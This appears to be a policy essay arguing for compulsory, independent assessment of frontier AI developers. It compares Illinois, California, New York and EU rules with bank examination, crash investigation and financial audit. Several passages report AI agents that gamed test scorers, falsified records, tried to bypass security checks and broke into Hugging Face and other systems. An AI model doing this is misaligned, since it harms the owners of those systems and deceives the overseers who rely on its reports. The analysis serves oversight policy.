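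Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information. Readers of METR and Redwood's monitor test at OpenAI had no assurance that they would be told this. But the developer decides what to redact, and the Act gives the auditor no express right to object publicly, as METR can at Anthropic. The state can also ask for the report, but the developer may redact that copy too.

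If the auditor finds that the company broke its own rules, the report has to explain how and recommend improvements, but the audit provisions don't oblige the company to follow them. Fines under the Act go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can seek them, according to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft. OpenAI took in $3 million about every 65 minutes in March 2026, so the fines alone won't deter it, but a published finding that it ignored its own safety rules might, especially before a sale of shares.

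### California and New York

The other two states with frontier AI laws, California and New York, do not require independent audits, according to a July comparison with the Illinois law by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both laws require large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but a company could comply by truthfully stating that it uses none.

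California added two more laws on 9 September. SB 813 directs the state to set up a framework for approving "independent verification organizations", outside bodies with the expertise to assess AI models (ISE Magazine, *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*). AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity (CIO Dive).

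Neither law appears to require a frontier developer to hire an auditor. They deal with the supply of auditors, while the Illinois Act creates demand for them. The Act requires "demonstrated competence" but mostly leaves the term undefined, so a developer could cite its auditor's California approval as evidence of competence. The strength of that evidence will depend on how strict California's approval standards are. A registry that checks an auditor's finances but not its ability to read a training log would help keep out the developer's business partners, but not incompetent firms.

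### What the European Commission can do

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Providers must test these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

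Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand documents and other information. If these aren't enough to judge whether a company complies, or if there is a systemic risk to investigate, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through an API (which software uses to send prompts to the model) or by other technical means, including source code. The Commission could probably obtain transcripts as information under Article 91, but neither article mentions interviews with staff.

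No American law reviewed here lets a public authority choose who examines a frontier developer. The EU AI Act gives the European Commission that power, but doesn't require the Commission to use it or to publish what its experts find.

If the result is bad, the Commission can order the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At OpenAI's March 2026 rate of revenue, 3% of annual turnover would be about $720 million, or 240 times the highest Illinois fine for a repeat violation.

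The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes how companies can meet these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models with systemic risk, and they choose the evaluators themselves. They can skip outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they search early for an evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and can't find one. Because so few assessors are available, a company could search in good faith and still qualify for the second exception. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

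### What Washington may add

In June, before the accord, Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). In September, advocacy groups were still asking the president to publish the framework for these reviews, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) shows.

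On 4 October, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to make recommendations. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that Clayton said the Force was considering mandatory incident reporting. He cited the example of Anthropic's agents, which had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. Officials had told Anthropic to help those affected, patch their systems and prevent it from happening again.

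Under its charter, the Super Intelligence Force will examine whether developers should have to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The charter as reported doesn't give outsiders a right to investigate such events. The Force could still propose such a right, because it has asked the president's science advisers to look at "model control and accountability", according to the conservative outlet RedState. The Force's 120 days end on 1 February 2027, the day after the target date for the board committees' first meetings, so it will have almost no time to learn from them.

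There is no sign that Congress had passed any law requiring frontier audits by early December. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, whose first title deals with the governance of frontier AI, but a draft creates no legal duties. Trahan has criticised the Force for lacking a durable strategy authorised by Congress. The accord also lacks authorisation from Congress, so a later president could ignore it.

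### The attack on Hugging Face as a test

If OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face again once all of these rules were in force, would OpenAI have to report the attack, and would it have to give outside investigators access?

| Instrument | In force in July 2026? | Duty to report the attack | Duty to admit outside investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No | No | No |
| California's transparency act | Yes | Arguable, within 15 days | No |
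| New York's RAISE Act | No | Arguable, within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Arguable, within 72 hours | Only the annual audit, from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and Code | Yes, but without the Commission's enforcement powers | Probably, within five days | If the Commission opens an evaluation |

The state laws are surprisingly weak here because of how they define a "critical safety incident". The Illinois definition has four parts, and California's is much the same. Two parts require death or bodily injury, and this incident caused neither. Another requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. That part covers unsupervised cyberattacks, but there is no evidence that this one came close to either threshold.

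The fourth part covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents falsified records and tried to get past security checks. But they were mostly trying to fool a scorer, and lawyers could dispute whether a scorer counts as a control and whether the catastrophic risk had materially increased.

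The definition excludes behaviour in a test "designed to elicit" it. That shouldn't have protected OpenAI, because ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, not deception of the developer. Still, OpenAI could have decided in good faith that it had nothing to report. The rule the Force is considering would be much clearer, because a hacking incident would count however much it costs.

Employees might force the company to reconsider. Illinois requires large developers to give safety staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on what has been done about their reports. Staff can also call a state hotline, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

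The public would learn little even if OpenAI did file a report. Illinois asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and it exempts the reports from its freedom of information law. The state will publish anonymised totals by January 2029 and every year after that. If the attack took place in July 2027, the public might learn 18 months later that one unnamed developer had one incident. California also keeps individual reports out of its public records, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one there in 2026.

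The EU's rules would require OpenAI to disclose more. The Code covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, and gives signatories five days to file a first report. Later reports must include an analysis of the root cause, which Greenblatt's team wasn't allowed to look for in the training process. However, OpenAI would write the analysis itself and send it to the Commission rather than the public.

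None of these laws or agreements makes an independent inquiry automatic. Under the accord, the companies promised controls to stop their models from hacking other systems, so an auditor could test whether OpenAI's controls had failed. But OpenAI would decide what the auditor saw, and the findings would go to its own board. In Illinois, an auditor could check months later whether OpenAI had followed its framework's rules for responding to incidents. That might answer some of the questions about OpenAI's safeguards and staff that the July 2026 agreement left out, but only if the framework contained a rule that OpenAI had broken.

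The Commission could go further by appointing its own experts, but it might struggle to get access to the research model that most of the agents ran on, because the Act applies to models on the EU market and OpenAI never intended to release that one. GPT-5.6 Sol was public, so the Commission could examine it and ask for its transcripts, which made up 122 of the 1,196 in OpenAI's final set. The Commission could argue that understanding what Sol's agents did requires reading the messages and transcripts of the agents they worked with. If OpenAI disagreed, the experts might have to wait for a court to decide before they could read the other 1,074.

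## Who should appoint, pay and empower the assessors

Under most arrangements in place by late 2026, the developer chooses its assessor and can decline to invite it back. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has compared METR's embedded team to the examiners whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. The comparison is only partly right, because bank examiners don't need the bank's permission to be there. American crash investigators and financial auditors work under two other sets of rules.

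| | Resident bank examiners | National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | Auditors of listed companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them | The regulator | The board, whose members the president nominates | The company's audit committee |
| Power to see evidence | All the bank's affairs, with officers under oath | Subpoenas and inspection of sites and records | No subpoena, but the company needs a complete audit |
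| Who pays | Banks, through fees to the regulator | Taxpayers | The company, which also helps fund the auditors' overseer |
| Part played by the firm | Answers questions and fixes problems | Supplies experts who help establish the facts | Prepares the accounts the auditor checks |
| What the public sees | Formal enforcement orders, but not examination reports | The main evidence and a full report | The auditor's opinion and parts of the overseer's inspections |

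### Bank examiners

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, bases examiners at the largest ones. The National Bank Act lets these examiners look into all of a bank's affairs. Another federal law lets a bank show its regulator privileged legal documents without losing the privilege against anyone else. A similar rule would let Anthropic show METR such documents without losing the right to withhold them from people who might sue.

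Examiners can have all this power and still fail to use it. In 2010, the OCC's lead examiner at Wells Fargo asked a senior executive about 700 whistleblower complaints that staff were gaming their sales incentives. The executive replied that the bank encouraged complaints and dealt with them. The OCC's own review in 2017 found no record that its examiners had investigated the root cause or pressed the bank to do so. Between 2009 and 2016, employees opened perhaps 3.5 million accounts that customers hadn't asked for.

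Customers couldn't know what the OCC had heard, because examination reports are confidential. METR's team at Anthropic has less power than a bank examiner but much more freedom to publish, so a regulator that copied banking completely would tell the public less than METR can now. Bank examiners can also compare a bank's capital with a required minimum, while nobody has agreed on a comparable number for how likely a model is to deceive its developer.

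### Crash investigators

The NTSB brings the companies involved into its investigations. After a plane crash, the manufacturer and the airline supply technical staff, who know the aircraft best, but they can't send lawyers or insurers. The companies help collect the facts and may propose conclusions. The board then does its own analysis and decides the probable cause. OpenAI's staff helped Greenblatt's team in a similar way, but OpenAI also agreed on the questions with the team and could cut the text.

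Nobody can use the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which makes it safer for companies to cooperate. The board can recommend changes, but it can't order them or punish companies.

The NTSB doesn't always find the cause of a crash before a similar one happens. In 1991, a Boeing 737 crashed at Colorado Springs and killed 25 people, and after 21 months the NTSB couldn't say why. Another 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994 and killed 132. The board didn't conclude until 1999 that a jammed valve had most likely moved the second plane's rudder the wrong way, and it later attributed the first crash to the same fault.

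Legal power also can't recover records that don't exist. When a panel blew off a Boeing 737 Max in 2024, Boeing could find no record of the factory work on that panel, and its security cameras had recorded over the footage. A law on AI incidents would therefore need to make developers keep their logs.

Investigators of AI incidents have one advantage over plane crash investigators because they can rerun the model. But an agent's misconduct is easier to hide than a plane crash and may be visible only to the company that runs the agent, so an AI version of the NTSB would need someone else to tell it when to investigate.

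### Financial auditors

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must file accounts that an outside auditor has checked. An auditor who can't get enough evidence has to say so, and the Securities and Exchange Commission generally won't accept accounts with an incomplete audit. A company that refuses to hand over a document the auditor needs therefore risks having its accounts rejected.

The audit profession largely policed itself until the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from auditing the company and $27 million from other work for it. In 2002, Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects samples of auditors' work and can fine or ban them.

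The board that oversees the auditors has failed too. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the audit firm KPMG obtained secret lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, from former board employees who had joined KPMG and from one employee still at the board. KPMG staff then revised the paperwork for some of those audits. In 2019, the firm paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating on internal exams.

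The White House accord and the Illinois law both let a company choose its own auditor, as financial audit does, but neither creates an overseer to inspect the auditor's work. A House bill would partly fill this gap. It would require independent security audits by auditors accredited by the Department of Commerce, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

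AI auditors would also have no equivalent of accounting standards, which define what counts as a misstatement. AEF-1, a standard that METR staff contributed to, covers evaluators' independence, access and transparency. It would help people tell good assessors from bad ones, but it doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable.

### The argument for compulsory access

The case for making embedded assessment compulsory has three premises:

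1. A developer can withdraw voluntary access.
2. Assessors who fear losing access soften their findings.
3. Developers that disclose problems bear costs that others avoid.

If these are true, access shouldn't depend on the developer's consent.

The first premise is true of the agreements, though no developer is known to have removed an assessor in 2026, and access has mostly widened. A developer can also deliver less than it promised. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for defined projects. thezvi welcomes these agreements but considers them well short of Altman's pledge.

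Developers are also less willing to face questioners they haven't chosen. Altman declined an invitation to a Senate hearing on AI agents (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The speaker of New York's city council said Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to testify to the council only after it threatened them with subpoenas (Ya Libnan, 2026, *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own*). Elon Musk's SpaceXAI stayed away even after the city subpoenaed it, so legal power works only if someone enforces it.

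The best evidence for the second premise is METR's admission that its need for good relations with companies affected its four-company report. Its investigators said much the same about the Hugging Face report. Both reports still contained findings that embarrassed developers, so the effect is probably greater on wording and omissions than on the main conclusions. Compulsory access wouldn't remove this pressure if the developer could still choose a different assessor next year, since even financial auditors, whose access is backed by law, want to keep their clients.

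OpenAI's experience supports the third premise. After OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, Senator Hawley opened an investigation, and a legal advocacy group asked a California court to bar OpenAI's agents from other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the lawsuit has no merit. A rival that had never searched its own transcripts would have had nothing to disclose and could have avoided both the investigation and the lawsuit.

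A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that no independent institution would have discovered the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents if the companies had kept quiet. That goes too far for the OpenAI attack, since Hugging Face's security team had noticed the intrusion. The claim is more convincing for the break-ins by Claude models, because the victims Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed them.

These premises make a good case against making access depend on each developer's goodwill, but they don't show that every developer needs assessors permanently on site. A public body with the power to inspect at short notice would also satisfy the argument. Hawley would rather make developers pay for the damage their models cause. Liability encourages developers to be careful, but it also discourages them from looking for incidents that nobody else has noticed, so it would work better alongside compulsory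 access than instead of it.

### Objections

Developers worry most about trade secrets. Compulsory assessment could increase the risk of leaks, because a developer could no longer turn away an assessor it distrusted. But a law can protect secrets better than a contract by making leaks a crime. The NTSB may publish a trade secret to protect health and safety, usually after giving the owner a chance to comment. An AI law could apply the same test and let the public authority, rather than the developer, decide what to publish. Assessors would also need to wait for a set period before working for a rival of a developer they had assessed.

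Daily contact can make assessors too sympathetic to the people they assess. An assessor who has lunch with the monitoring team every day may start to accept its explanations, much as the OCC accepted Wells Fargo's. Regulators can rotate assessors and have people who have never worked at the company review their conclusions. But an assessor who rotates out after a year takes away much of what they have learned about the company's systems.

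A compulsory assessment could also reassure the public more than it should. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that we can learn much from test results about settings that were not tested. This is a strong reason not to let assessors certify a company as safe. They should instead report which claims they tested, what they found and which systems they did not examine, although some readers will still assume that an assessed company is safe.

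Employees may become more guarded if anything they tell an assessor could end up in court. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI already restricts how Apollo can use what employees tell it. If an engineer says a monitor was off for a week, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. A law could instead protect employees who speak to assessors and, as with crash reports, keep the assessors' conclusions out of damages suits. Victims could still sue using the underlying logs.

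The shortage of qualified people is the best argument for phasing in assessments. If a law required full assessments of every developer next year, companies would fill the assessor positions with whoever was available. Congress could start with the few largest developers and the riskiest work, and add the rest as assessors train more staff.

Some politicians object to any state involvement. House speaker Mike Johnson warned that rushing to regulate AI would lose the race to China, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Assessment needn't slow a developer much, since assessors can do most of their work while the company trains its models. Orders to stop training would slow it, so lawmakers should decide separately whether to grant that power.

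A government could also misuse what its assessors learn, or tell them what to conclude. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, supposedly an independent division, were reporting informally to a White House office. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found in September that neither officials nor companies had to publish the results of the government's voluntary tests of new models, or say who had taken part.

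An independent board would be safer, but a president could still interfere with it. No more than three of the NTSB's five members may belong to the same party, yet President Trump removed its vice-chair in 2025. Private assessors with their own right to publish would provide some protection, because they could still publish if a president replaced the board.

### Conflicts of interest

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that he joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR.

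Neither fact shows that anyone changed a finding, and such ties will be common in a field this small. Banning former employees of developers would exclude many of the people who understand how frontier training works. Published rules on who must declare a tie and who must step aside would be better than a ban.

US federal law requires senior bank examiners to wait a year before working for a bank they examined. AI assessors could face the same wait before joining a developer they assessed, and assessors hired from a developer could spend their first year working only on other companies. Assessors should hold no shares in any frontier developer and sell no other services to the ones they assess. The KPMG case also suggests that only staff who need the list of systems due for inspection should see it.

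METR's funding rules are already stricter than most. According to its description of its funding, METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. A small part of its income comes from advising the European AI Office on how to assess loss-of-control risks. This is much less worrying than taking developers' money, but if the Commission appointed METR to examine a model using methods METR had helped to design, someone else should check the methods.

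### What METR, the developers and their critics want

In March 2025, METR advised the White House to prepare for rules that might require external oversight of AI development above some threshold of scale (METR's comment on the government's AI Action Plan). After the Hugging Face attack, it asked for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the most serious incidents.

METR's president, Chris Painter, stressed at the Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). He said the Hugging Face break-in was "just an offshoot" of the agents' effort to cheat on their tests, and warned that people often can't supervise agents in detail.

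Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Painter used a hearing to urge companies and the government to tell the public more about what models can do, how well safeguards work, and what incidents have occurred. This is a more modest request than compulsory access. Publication would help outsiders ask better questions, but they would still depend on the developer for the answers. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, recommended at the same hearing that models be independently evaluated throughout their development.

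Anthropic has invited assessors in voluntarily and on better terms than its rivals. It has also cited bank examiners, which makes it harder to argue that such oversight is unworkable. OpenAI has gone further in calling for legislation. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote in September that it wants to work with Congress on national AI safety regulation, Semafor reports. That commits OpenAI to little until it says whether a regulator should be able to choose its assessors.

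Critics of voluntary oversight mainly object that developers control what others learn. Branch (2026) points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that developers largely decide what information reaches researchers and officials. Ten House members from both parties wrote in a letter that the country can't rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. They noted that OpenAI hadn't known for about a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face.

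Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and can work with groups such as METR. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* instead proposes licensed private verifiers, with the government setting the acceptable level of risk. These proposals are compatible because the federal body could investigate incidents while the private verifiers routinely check companies.

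### How to divide the work

Embedded assessors could do the routine work. A public authority would license them, assign one assessment organisation to each large developer for a fixed term of perhaps two years, and pay it from a levy on the industry. The developer could object to an assessor with a conflict of interest but couldn't choose a friendlier organisation. The assessors would report on the whole company twice a year.

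A team separate from the assessors should investigate serious incidents. An assessor who approved a monitor that later failed has a stake in what the investigation finds. Similarly, Congress made the NTSB fully independent of the Department of Transportation in the 1970s because its investigations might have to criticise the department's own rules.

The authority would decide which incidents developers must report, require developers to preserve logs, inspect samples of the assessors' work, and rule on disputed redactions. It could order fixes, but the assessors and investigators would publish under their own names.

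Incident investigations make up about a quarter of the estimated workload for five developers, so about 12 of the 50 assessors would be investigators and 38 would do the routine work. The authority would need its own staff as well.

An embedded assessor at OpenAI might have heard on 5 July 2026 that agents had overloaded the package server, and asked, before OpenAI restarted its tests two days later, how the agents had gained administrator access. Once Hugging Face reported the break-in, investigators could have ordered OpenAI to copy the message board immediately and keep the main model on an isolated machine. They could then have rerun the model and examined its training, which METR and Redwood could not do. The authority could have kept similar tests on hold until someone outside OpenAI had checked the new safeguards.
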